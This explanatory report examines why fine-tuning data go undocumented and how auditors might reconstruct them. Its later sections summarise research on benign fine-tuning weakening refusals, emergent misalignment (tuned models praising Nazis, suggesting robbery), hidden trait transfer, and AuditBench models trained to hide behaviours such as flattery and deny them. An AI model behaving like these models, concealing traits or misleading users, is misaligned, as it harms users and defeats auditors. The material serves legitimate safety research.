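Public fine-tuning datasets can still be poorly documented. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and others traced the origins of more than 1,800 public datasets used to fine-tune language models. They found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that the licences listed had an error rate of more than 50%.

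A dataset's licence can easily get lost. Suppose a university publishes 5,000 questions and answers about banking and allows only non-commercial use. A researcher combines them with 50 other datasets and uploads the collection without filling in the licence field. The company building the bank's complaints sorter downloads the collection and assumes it can use everything in it. Each later copy adds another step between the questions and the page that stated their original terms.

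This audit didn't compare fine-tuning data with pre-training data, although it is sometimes treated as evidence that fine-tuning data are worse documented. It also examined only one part of the record. A dataset with the wrong licence may still be available to read in full, which makes it much easier to investigate than a private dataset with only a list of sources.

The audit's results are three years old and concern public datasets, whereas the leading developers increasingly buy new data or generate it. The researchers could correct missing licences by finding the original papers and websites, but outsiders cannot do this for datasets that developers keep secret.

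### Why missing fine-tuning data are harder to replace

The best argument for the common claim that fine-tuning data are less documented is that researchers can learn less from a brief description of fine-tuning data than from one of pre-training data. If a developer says only that it pre-trained a model on Common Crawl and Wikipedia, which are both public, a researcher can study the kind of material the model saw, even without knowing exactly which pages the developer kept. If a developer says only that contractors wrote its fine-tuning data, the researcher has nothing similar to study. The contractors' answers, and the instructions that would explain them, may exist only on the developer's computers.

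Public sources are a poor substitute for the real dataset, though. As Islam and Zaman point out, naming Common Crawl doesn't show which pages a developer selected or how it changed them. Earlier research on C4, a public dataset made from Common Crawl, found that its filters removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. Researchers could discover this because C4 was public. If a company had applied the same filters privately, researchers couldn't have found the problem from its statement that it used Common Crawl.

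Fine-tuning datasets are also small enough for people to read, so withholding them prevents outsiders from checking them in full, which is rarely possible with pre-training data. At two minutes each, one person could read all 13,000 of InstructGPT's demonstrations in about 11 working weeks. The 800,000 examples for DeepSeek-R1 would take one person about 13 years, but a team could still read them. Reading the 1.2 trillion tokens that AI21 reported in 2024 would take one person almost 7,000 years without a break. At that scale, even someone with full access has to rely on samples and automatic searches.

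Whether downstream fine-tuning data are less documented than pre-training data depends on who needs the information. The bank holds its own 5,000 complaints but can't see the lab's data, so for the bank the fine-tuning data are much better documented. A customer whose fraud report went to the mortgage team can at least look up the lab's brief description of its training data, but probably can't find out that the bank fine-tuned a model at all.

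Neither the Index nor Islam and Zaman's study covers organisations like the bank. Download records from Hugging Face show that public training data are becoming rarer among adapted models, but the records don't cover the bank either, because it has no reason to publish its sorter.

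## Why do developers keep fine-tuning data private?

Companies have several reasons to keep fine-tuning data private, but most of them apply more strongly to publishing the data than to describing it. The bank could say how many complaints it used, when customers wrote them, who labelled them and what instructions the labellers had, without letting the public read the 5,000 complaints themselves. A customer whose fraud report went to the mortgage team might learn enough from a one-page description.

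### Competition

Rival labs pre-train on much of the same web text, so post-training is one of the main ways to make a model better than the others. Post-training data are also expensive to produce and cheap to copy. If a lab pays lawyers $300 an hour to write 10,000 checklists, and each takes two hours, the lab spends $6 million on checklists that competitors could download for free if it published them.

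Even a description of fine-tuning data can reveal a developer's plans to competitors. A lab that disclosed buying thousands of tasks about insurance claims would show its rivals which customers it wanted next. xAI makes a similar argument in its lawsuit against a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that xAI told the court in January 2026 that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI later argued that even an incomplete list of its sources could show competitors which data to gather.

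The argument failed its first test in March, when a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had talked about the industry in general instead of saying what was special about its own data. xAI had also acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". That overlap weakens the case for hiding which websites a company crawled, since its rivals have probably crawled them too, but it hardly affects the case for hiding demonstrations and graders, which each company makes or buys for itself. xAI has appealed, and the appeal court hadn't ruled by late November.

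### Contracts and the Mercor breach

A developer may have promised to keep data confidential. A software company that trained one complaint-sorting model on data from three banks would presumably have promised each bank that the other two would never see its complaints. Data contractors also keep their clients' secrets, sometimes from the people doing the work, which is why Katya didn't know whose AI she was training.

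In March 2026 hackers put this confidentiality at risk by breaching Mercor, one of the companies that supply training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They used a tampered version of LiteLLM, a popular open-source library, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta stopped all its work with Mercor. AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that two sources told WIRED the pause was indefinite, and others said more labs were reconsidering their work with the company. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*. Anthropic also investigated.

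The labs' response shows how much they value these data. But competing labs had given their secrets to the same supplier, so one break-in could put several labs' data at risk. The confidentiality agreements that kept the data from the public couldn't prevent theft.

A lab negotiates such agreements, so it could insist on the right to name its supplier, say where the workers live and publish the instructions it gave them. OpenAI disclosed all of this for InstructGPT. A small downstream developer has less bargaining power. A bank, for example, might refuse to let its software supplier disclose anything.

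### Privacy

Privacy is the best reason not to publish downstream fine-tuning data or usage data. The bank's customer complaints contain names and account numbers, and removing those may not be enough to make the complaints anonymous. If a customer complained about losing $40,000 the day after a funeral, the neighbours could probably work out who it was.

Records about the people who produce the data are also sensitive. Bindley (2026) reports in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits within weeks of the breach, which allegedly exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. A complete record of who labelled a dataset could therefore harm the labellers if it leaked.

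Privacy is a much weaker reason not to describe the data. The bank can say that it used 5,000 complaints from 2025, and that they contained account details, without identifying any customer. Companies also leave out information that would help people protect their privacy without exposing anyone. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others don't explain whether or how the companies remove a user's data from their training data when the user asks for deletion.

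### Copyright and distillation

A company that lists its training data gives evidence to people who might sue it. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, points out that authors generally can't tell whether a developer used their work, because developers and their data suppliers hold the proof. Copyright cases can be very expensive for developers, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

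The law is also unsettled in the United States. In the Anthropic case, the judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The same year, another court rejected Ross Intelligence's fair-use defence in a lawsuit brought by Thomson Reuters. Even a company that believes its training was lawful could have good reason to say little about it. Wan and colleagues agree that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure.

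Copyright is probably a smaller worry for demonstrations that a lab commissions, since the lab presumably owns them. Distillation is a bigger worry, because a developer that names the model it distilled may be admitting that it broke a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict doing so without permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

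Some researchers have nonetheless disclosed that they trained on the output of other companies' models. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. That is a better description of a fine-tuning dataset than most companies give. Two years later, Reuters cited the paper, along with papers by researchers at Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan, as evidence of how Chinese developers use American models. Other developers may well conclude that it is safer not to name the models whose output they trained on.

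By then distillation had become a dispute between governments. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe fraudulent accounts, proxy services that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. They say this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government ordered it.

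Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies allege Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

China rejected the claims the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In July, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson had said that similar accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Chinese officials also told their American counterparts that month that distillation is a standard technique.

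They are right about distillation itself. Even the American agencies call it "legitimate and useful", according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But this doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts, because a company can use a standard technique on data it had no right to collect. It is also unclear how a court would rule. CyberScoop describes the accusation as one of illegal distillation, while Reuters says distillation isn't illegal. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

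A company's disclosure may be incomplete, and outsiders may have no way to check it. The Transparency Index gives companies a point for disclosing which models their own model derives from, including any that they distilled. DeepSeek earned the point for R1, while OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI didn't earn it for their models. But the US agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 on synthetic data from a distillation campaign. If they are right, DeepSeek's public account was incomplete, and the Index's researchers couldn't have discovered this from the documents they scored. Companies that build on Qwen or Kimi models, as Thomson Reuters and Cursor did, could face questions about data they never saw.

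### Security

Published training data could help someone manipulate a model. If the bank released its labelled complaints, a fraudster could study which wording makes the sorter send a complaint to the branches team instead of the fraud team. If a lab released its graders, another developer could train a model to score well on them without learning the task. And if a company named a public forum where it collects new examples each month, someone could post false ones there.

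These risks are plausible, but they depend on fairly exact details, and a broad description would rarely help an attacker much. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models' weights from theft, which is a more sensitive matter than the size of a dataset. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues think companies can give this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

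Secrecy can also hide problems in the data. None of the 13 companies discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure its model's abilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a model's high score is due to its training data including the test questions.

One recommendation in the September advisory could also make private records more important. The agencies suggest that AI providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web points out that a provider could wrongly suspect an ordinary customer, who would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If the bank had used that provider's model to label some of its complaints, it would need a record of which labels came from the model to find and replace the bad ones.

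### Habit

Sometimes a company doesn't describe its data because nobody has asked it to. Documentation practices developed around large public datasets, whose creators have a reason to explain what they contain because they want other people to use them. A dataset that a bank builds for its own use has no outside users. It may also change often. An engineer might delete 40 bad examples on Monday, add 200 on Wednesday and retrain the model on Friday, so a written description would be out of date within a week.

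It is hard to know how much secrecy comes from habit, because companies rarely give habit as a reason. But one company that declined to take part in the 2025 Index said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses.

Frequent changes make documentation harder but don't prevent it. The bank could keep a dated copy of each version of its training file with a sentence explaining what changed. California's law lets developers give ranges or estimates for datasets that keep changing. The seven companies that submitted reports to the Index had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer 100 questions. That seems manageable for a large company but might be a burden for a small software supplier.

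### Some companies disclose anyway

IBM earned all 34 of the Index's points for explaining how it built its model, even though it also has competitors, contracts and lawyers. Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM also disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments.

The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high overall as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the four earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Wan and colleagues conclude that "organizational choice" is a core factor in this kind of transparency.

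That seems right, but four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, disclosed almost as little about its data as the consumer companies did. The other three may also have less to lose. A leading lab probably wouldn't gain much from knowing how IBM built a model with 8 billion parameters, but IBM might gain a lot from knowing how OpenAI built its models. OpenAI itself was much more open in 2022, when it had fewer serious rivals. So secrecy is partly a choice, but openness probably hurts some companies more than others.

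### What if only an auditor sees the data?

A company could show its data to a regulator or an independent auditor without publishing them. Some of the reasons for secrecy would then matter much less. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong each reason is.

| Reason | Against publishing the data | Against describing them publicly | Against showing them to an auditor or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
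| Competition | Strong | Moderate, if the description reveals plans | Weak |
| Contracts | Strong until the parties change them | Moderate | Weak, if the contract allows audits |
| Privacy | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Legal exposure | Strong | Strong | Strong for a regulator, weaker for a confidential audit |
| Security | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Habit | Weak | Weak | Weak, but the records may not exist |

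An auditor doesn't sell a competing model, so the main danger is a leak. The Mercor breach shows that such leaks happen, and an auditor holding data from several labs would be an obvious target. The auditor could reduce the risk by reading the data on the developer's computers instead of taking copies. This would also help protect the bank's customers, although a stranger would still read their complaints.

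Legal exposure is harder to remove, because a regulator who finds pirated books or another company's outputs in the data might act on it. Kochetkov uses the term "strategic opacity" for developers keeping their systems closed to avoid accountability. The public has no reason to help a developer hide a violation, but a developer that has followed the law may still fear expensive lawsuits, and a confidential audit would give it some protection from them.

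Confidential access also leaves most people uninformed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a court brief in which the institute supports California's law and argues that people need information about AI systems to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The customer whose fraud report was misrouted couldn't read a confidential audit of the bank's sorter, and might never learn that one existed.

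Habit is the weakest reason for keeping fine-tuning data private, but it can make an audit impossible. If a bank overwrites its training file every week, an auditor who later investigates a decision from March will find only the latest version.

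## How much can a small fine-tuning dataset change, and can an outsider tell?

The bank's 5,000 complaints are a tiny amount of text next to the trillions of tokens in pre-training. But researchers have found several cases where a few thousand examples, or fewer, changed a model much more than the dataset's owner intended, so losing the record of even a small dataset can be more than a minor problem.

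### A thousand examples can make an assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set was about as long as five or six novels.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of five other models. They tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

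Choosing examples carefully improved results more than adding examples did. A smaller model fine-tuned on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than the same model fine-tuned on 2,000 unfiltered answers. A record that gave only the number of examples would not show this difference in quality.

LIMA was compared with products from April 2023, and the people who wrote most of the test prompts had talked with those who wrote training prompts, which may have helped LIMA. Still, the result shows how little data can turn a base model into a usable assistant. A dataset that teaches only style could also do harm, because a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests may be partly a matter of style. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

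### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether models still refuse such requests after a customer fine-tunes them on harmless data. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a small Llama 2 chat model and three public datasets designed to make models more useful. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that OpenAI's or Meta's rules prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

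| Model | Fine-tuning dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training them to be helpful may have made them less likely to refuse. Adding between 250 and 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's figure to about 20%, still far above its level before fine-tuning. The models were consistently more vulnerable in some categories, including fraud, which would matter to a bank.

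Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have found the same problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%, apparently a much smaller effect than in the earlier models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the problem in models that process sound. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several papers in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety, and points out that content filters can't catch such examples because they contain nothing harmful.

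Weaker refusals would hardly matter in the bank's sorter, which replies with only a team's name, but they could matter a lot if the bank later used the same tuned model to draft replies to customers. The original developer's safety results would describe the model as it was before the bank tuned it.

### Insecure code and broad bad behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered a stranger effect while fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security flaw. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), it also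 praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

The study had two useful controls. A model tuned on secure code didn't behave this way. A model tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes didn't either on the original tests. A reviewer who examined only the code, and not the requests, could therefore have missed what made the difference.

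The model misbehaved less often than the most quoted figure, about 20%, suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because their results were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues reproduced the result and found that the data didn't have to be code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. Every incorrect dataset made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more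 likely to overlook them.

The team got the same effect from reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Data written by people produced broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary mistakes in the bank's complaint labels therefore give much less reason to expect broad misalignment than thousands of deliberately bad answers would.

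### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues think fine-tuning brings out a character the model learned to imitate in pre-training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret, and found one part they associate with toxic characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

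Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the model generalises from its training data fairly predictably. As a network processes a prompt, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activations for the training prompts and for hundreds of unrelated prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give worse answers to the unrelated prompts whose activations had been closer to the average for the training data. The correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models that had only been told to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

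Li and colleagues report the correlation for whichever layer of each network gave the strongest one, which makes the result look stronger than it is. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could partly predict behaviour afterwards.

The format of the examples also matters. When Li and colleagues changed the format but kept the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A summary describing both versions as "6,000 items of incorrect medical advice" would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it which was more dangerous. Someone with the examples and the original model's weights might be able to predict which prompts to worry about.

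### The same data can have different effects

Most models don't reliably develop emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and on secure code, twice each with different random choices, and compared the results. Three models became misaligned once, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did both times. Those two were among the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters each, so passing a test on a small model doesn't establish that a dataset is safe for a larger one.

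The length of training also affected misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after eight steps, with no measurable misalignment. By the end of the run, at about 40 steps, it was clearly misaligned. Both versions came from the same file and the same original model. In all the cases where misalignment appeared, the models had first learned an average of 93% of the task, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. They couldn't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't give customers the intermediate checkpoints, but greatly reducing the learning rate removed about three-quarters of GPT-4o's misalignment and preserved nearly all its performance on the task.

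Real datasets usually mix good and bad examples, which seems to reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that another round of fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment on their tests. But the bad behaviour may only be hidden. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when it was asked the same questions and told to format its answers as Python code. Training on up to 10,000 good examples afterwards didn't fully remove this hidden behaviour either.

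In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. A tester who knew about the fish recipes might think to ask about fishing, but without the dataset or a decent description of it, a tester would probably conclude that the model was fine.

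### Traits can pass through unrelated data

In all those cases, a careful reader could at least have found the bad examples. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, shows that this isn't always possible. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the experiment:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
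2. They delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud's team reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's service, and also found it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model.

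The transfer of a teacher's preference to its student is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists each and found that LoRA adapters that were too small or too large passed on little or nothing, and that full fine-tuning removed the effect. The system prompt mattered too. With one adapter size, a student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

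Nief and colleagues therefore call it an unstable way to pass on behaviour, which is a good reason not to expect it in every model trained on another model's output. That instability is less reassuring to someone investigating a particular model, because LoRA is very common and OpenAI doesn't explain how its service fine-tunes models.

More recent experiments have passed on biases through ordinary text. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes how researchers removed every explicit mention of a bias from a teacher's answers, and students still picked it up. None of the data-checking methods those researchers tried could reliably detect the bias, even when the checker knew what to look for. Jürß and Liò did better by comparing the teacher's answers with clean ones and measuring which topics the difference most resembled. On a scale where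 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which model had written the data, and 0.46 when they didn't.

So even a full description of a dataset may not be enough to predict its effect. "Ten thousand lists of three-digit numbers" describes the cat data completely and accurately, and someone could read every list without finding any mention of cats. Knowing which model wrote the lists, and what prompt it had, would be more useful than having the lists. If the bank had a large model invent 1,000 complaints about its new savings account, it would be worth recording which model it used, even if the complaints looked normal.

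### Comparing a tuned model with the original

Suppose the bank has lost its training file, and an investigator has only the sorter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a narrowly tuned model can reveal a surprising amount about its training data. Their method runs the tuned model and the original on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and compares their activations at each of the first five tokens:

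difference = average of (tuned model's activations − original model's activations)

The researchers then translate the difference into the words it most resembles. They also add a magnified version of it to the tuned model's activations while the model writes, which pushes the model towards its fine-tuning data. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about cake.

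The method was tested on 33 models that researchers had deliberately given unusual traits or false beliefs. With these clues, GPT-5, acting as the investigator, identified at least the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without them, it did so in 39%, even with ten times as many chances to question the model. It identified more specific details in 30% of cases with the clues and 1% without.

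The method would probably work on the bank's sorter, because its examples are all complaints about one bank. An investigator might learn that someone had trained it on banking complaints, but not that a clerk had mislabelled 40 of them. Broader training is harder to detect, and the researchers found little or no trace of the general training that turns a base model into a chatbot. The investigator also failed in most cases when the fine-tuning data was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Developers often add ordinary text anyway, as Thomson Reuters did.

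### Testing whether one model descends from another

An investigator may not even know which original model to compare with. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that requires only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. The investigator gives the same random prompts to the unknown model and its suspected parent, and counts how often they choose the same next token:

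similarity = number of prompts with the same next token / total number of prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the investigator repeats the comparison with several control models. If the bank's sorter agreed with Qwen on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410, that would be strong evidence that it came from Qwen. A statistical test checks whether the suspected parent's lead over every control is too large to be luck, and limits the overall risk of a false alarm due to chance to 5%.

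Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. When the test identified a parent, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the Qwen model that Thomson is built on. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, and they warn that heavy retraining could weaken the similarity. Two models trained on similar data might also agree so often that they look related when they aren't.

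A successful test could fill a gap in a model's lineage, such as the Qwen model missing from Thomson Reuters' launch announcement. It wouldn't identify the fine-tuning data.

### Recovering the examples themselves

Models sometimes write out their own training examples. Chat models are post-trained on conversations with special markers around each message. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave open-weight models only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models generated a user's question and then an answer, and many of the results closely matched real training examples.

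Most of the work used OLMo 2, because Ai2 has published the model's post-training data. The researchers generated a million samples and looked for the closest match to each among 939,000 real examples. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic problem, including its correct answer, but changed the wrong options. An ordinary text comparison wouldn't have counted that as a match, so they used a model that compares meaning. They estimate that ordinary text comparisons miss at least nine-tenths of what can be recovered.

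They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on about 930,000 recovered examples. On most tests, it did about as well as a copy trained on the real data, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions. They were surprised that they could also recover questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, because that kind of training doesn't directly teach a model to repeat the questions.

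The researchers knew which samples were genuine because they had the real dataset to compare them with. An investigator without that dataset couldn't tell whether a recovered complaint was real, a mixture of several, or invented. The model was also more likely to reproduce examples that resembled others in its training data, so a single odd complaint that caused a problem might never be recovered.

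### Looking for hidden behaviour

An investigator could also ignore the data and look for the behaviour it caused. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* to measure how well this works. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

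The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained one set of models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another set on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The simpler method used only examples of good concealment, while the tougher one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Using every combination of these methods for each behaviour produced 56 models.

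The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
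| Chat, plus many prompts that got the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers that the model had to finish after someone else began them | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool. Making models more "honest" backfired because they reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Tools that read activations helped with some models, but none was among the three best overall.

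Having the model write the user's next message worked especially well for exposing the behaviour that favoured Anthropic. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked there, which led the agent to test how the model treated Anthropic employees. With this technique, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found it through ordinary chat.

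The training method mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in models trained on documents and given the simpler training against confession, but only 22.2% in models trained on conversations and given the tougher version. On that harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat. An auditor who finds nothing therefore needs to know how the model was trained before deciding how reassuring that result is.

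These results could overstate what an investigator can find, because ten guesses is generous and a behaviour that researchers implanted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. They could also understate it, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026 standards and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools.

### What access each method needs

The bank could try all these methods if it had fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own machines. With a closed model, it would have far fewer options, and its customers would have almost none.

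| Method | Access needed | Bank using an open-weight model | Bank using a closed model | Bank's customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing activations | Weights of the tuned and original models | Yes | No | No |
| Testing descent | Free choice of prompts for the tuned model, possible parents and controls | Yes | Usually | No |
| Recovering examples | Control of the markers around each message | Yes | Usually not | No |
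| Looking for behaviour by chat | Free choice of prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| AuditBench's best tools | Control of the chat format, or of how an answer begins | Yes | Usually not, or only in part | No |

A customer of a closed model never receives the weights, because anyone who had a copy could run the model without paying. The service also adds the markers around each message, which is why Barbero and colleagues say their method doesn't directly apply to closed models. The bank customer whose fraud report went to the mortgage team has even less access, because the sorter is given only complaints and outputs one of four team names, which only the bank's staff see.

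The developer doesn't have these problems. Wang and colleagues could look inside fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI. A company that hosts a tuned model could in principle compare it with the original for a customer or an auditor and share only the results, not the weights.

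## What happens to the record when a model is passed on or changed after release?

Written records tend to lose detail each time someone adapts a model and passes it on. They can also become inaccurate after release, because providers sometimes change their systems without telling anyone. These gaps matter most to people like the bank's customers, who can't test the model and have only the written record to rely on.

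### Family trees on Hugging Face

Suppose the bank's software supplier builds the complaints sorter on a model from Hugging Face. A hobbyist made that model by fine-tuning somebody else's fine-tuned version of Qwen. The supplier knows only what is on the model card and in a few tags about the model, short labels for things like the licence, the language and the parent model.

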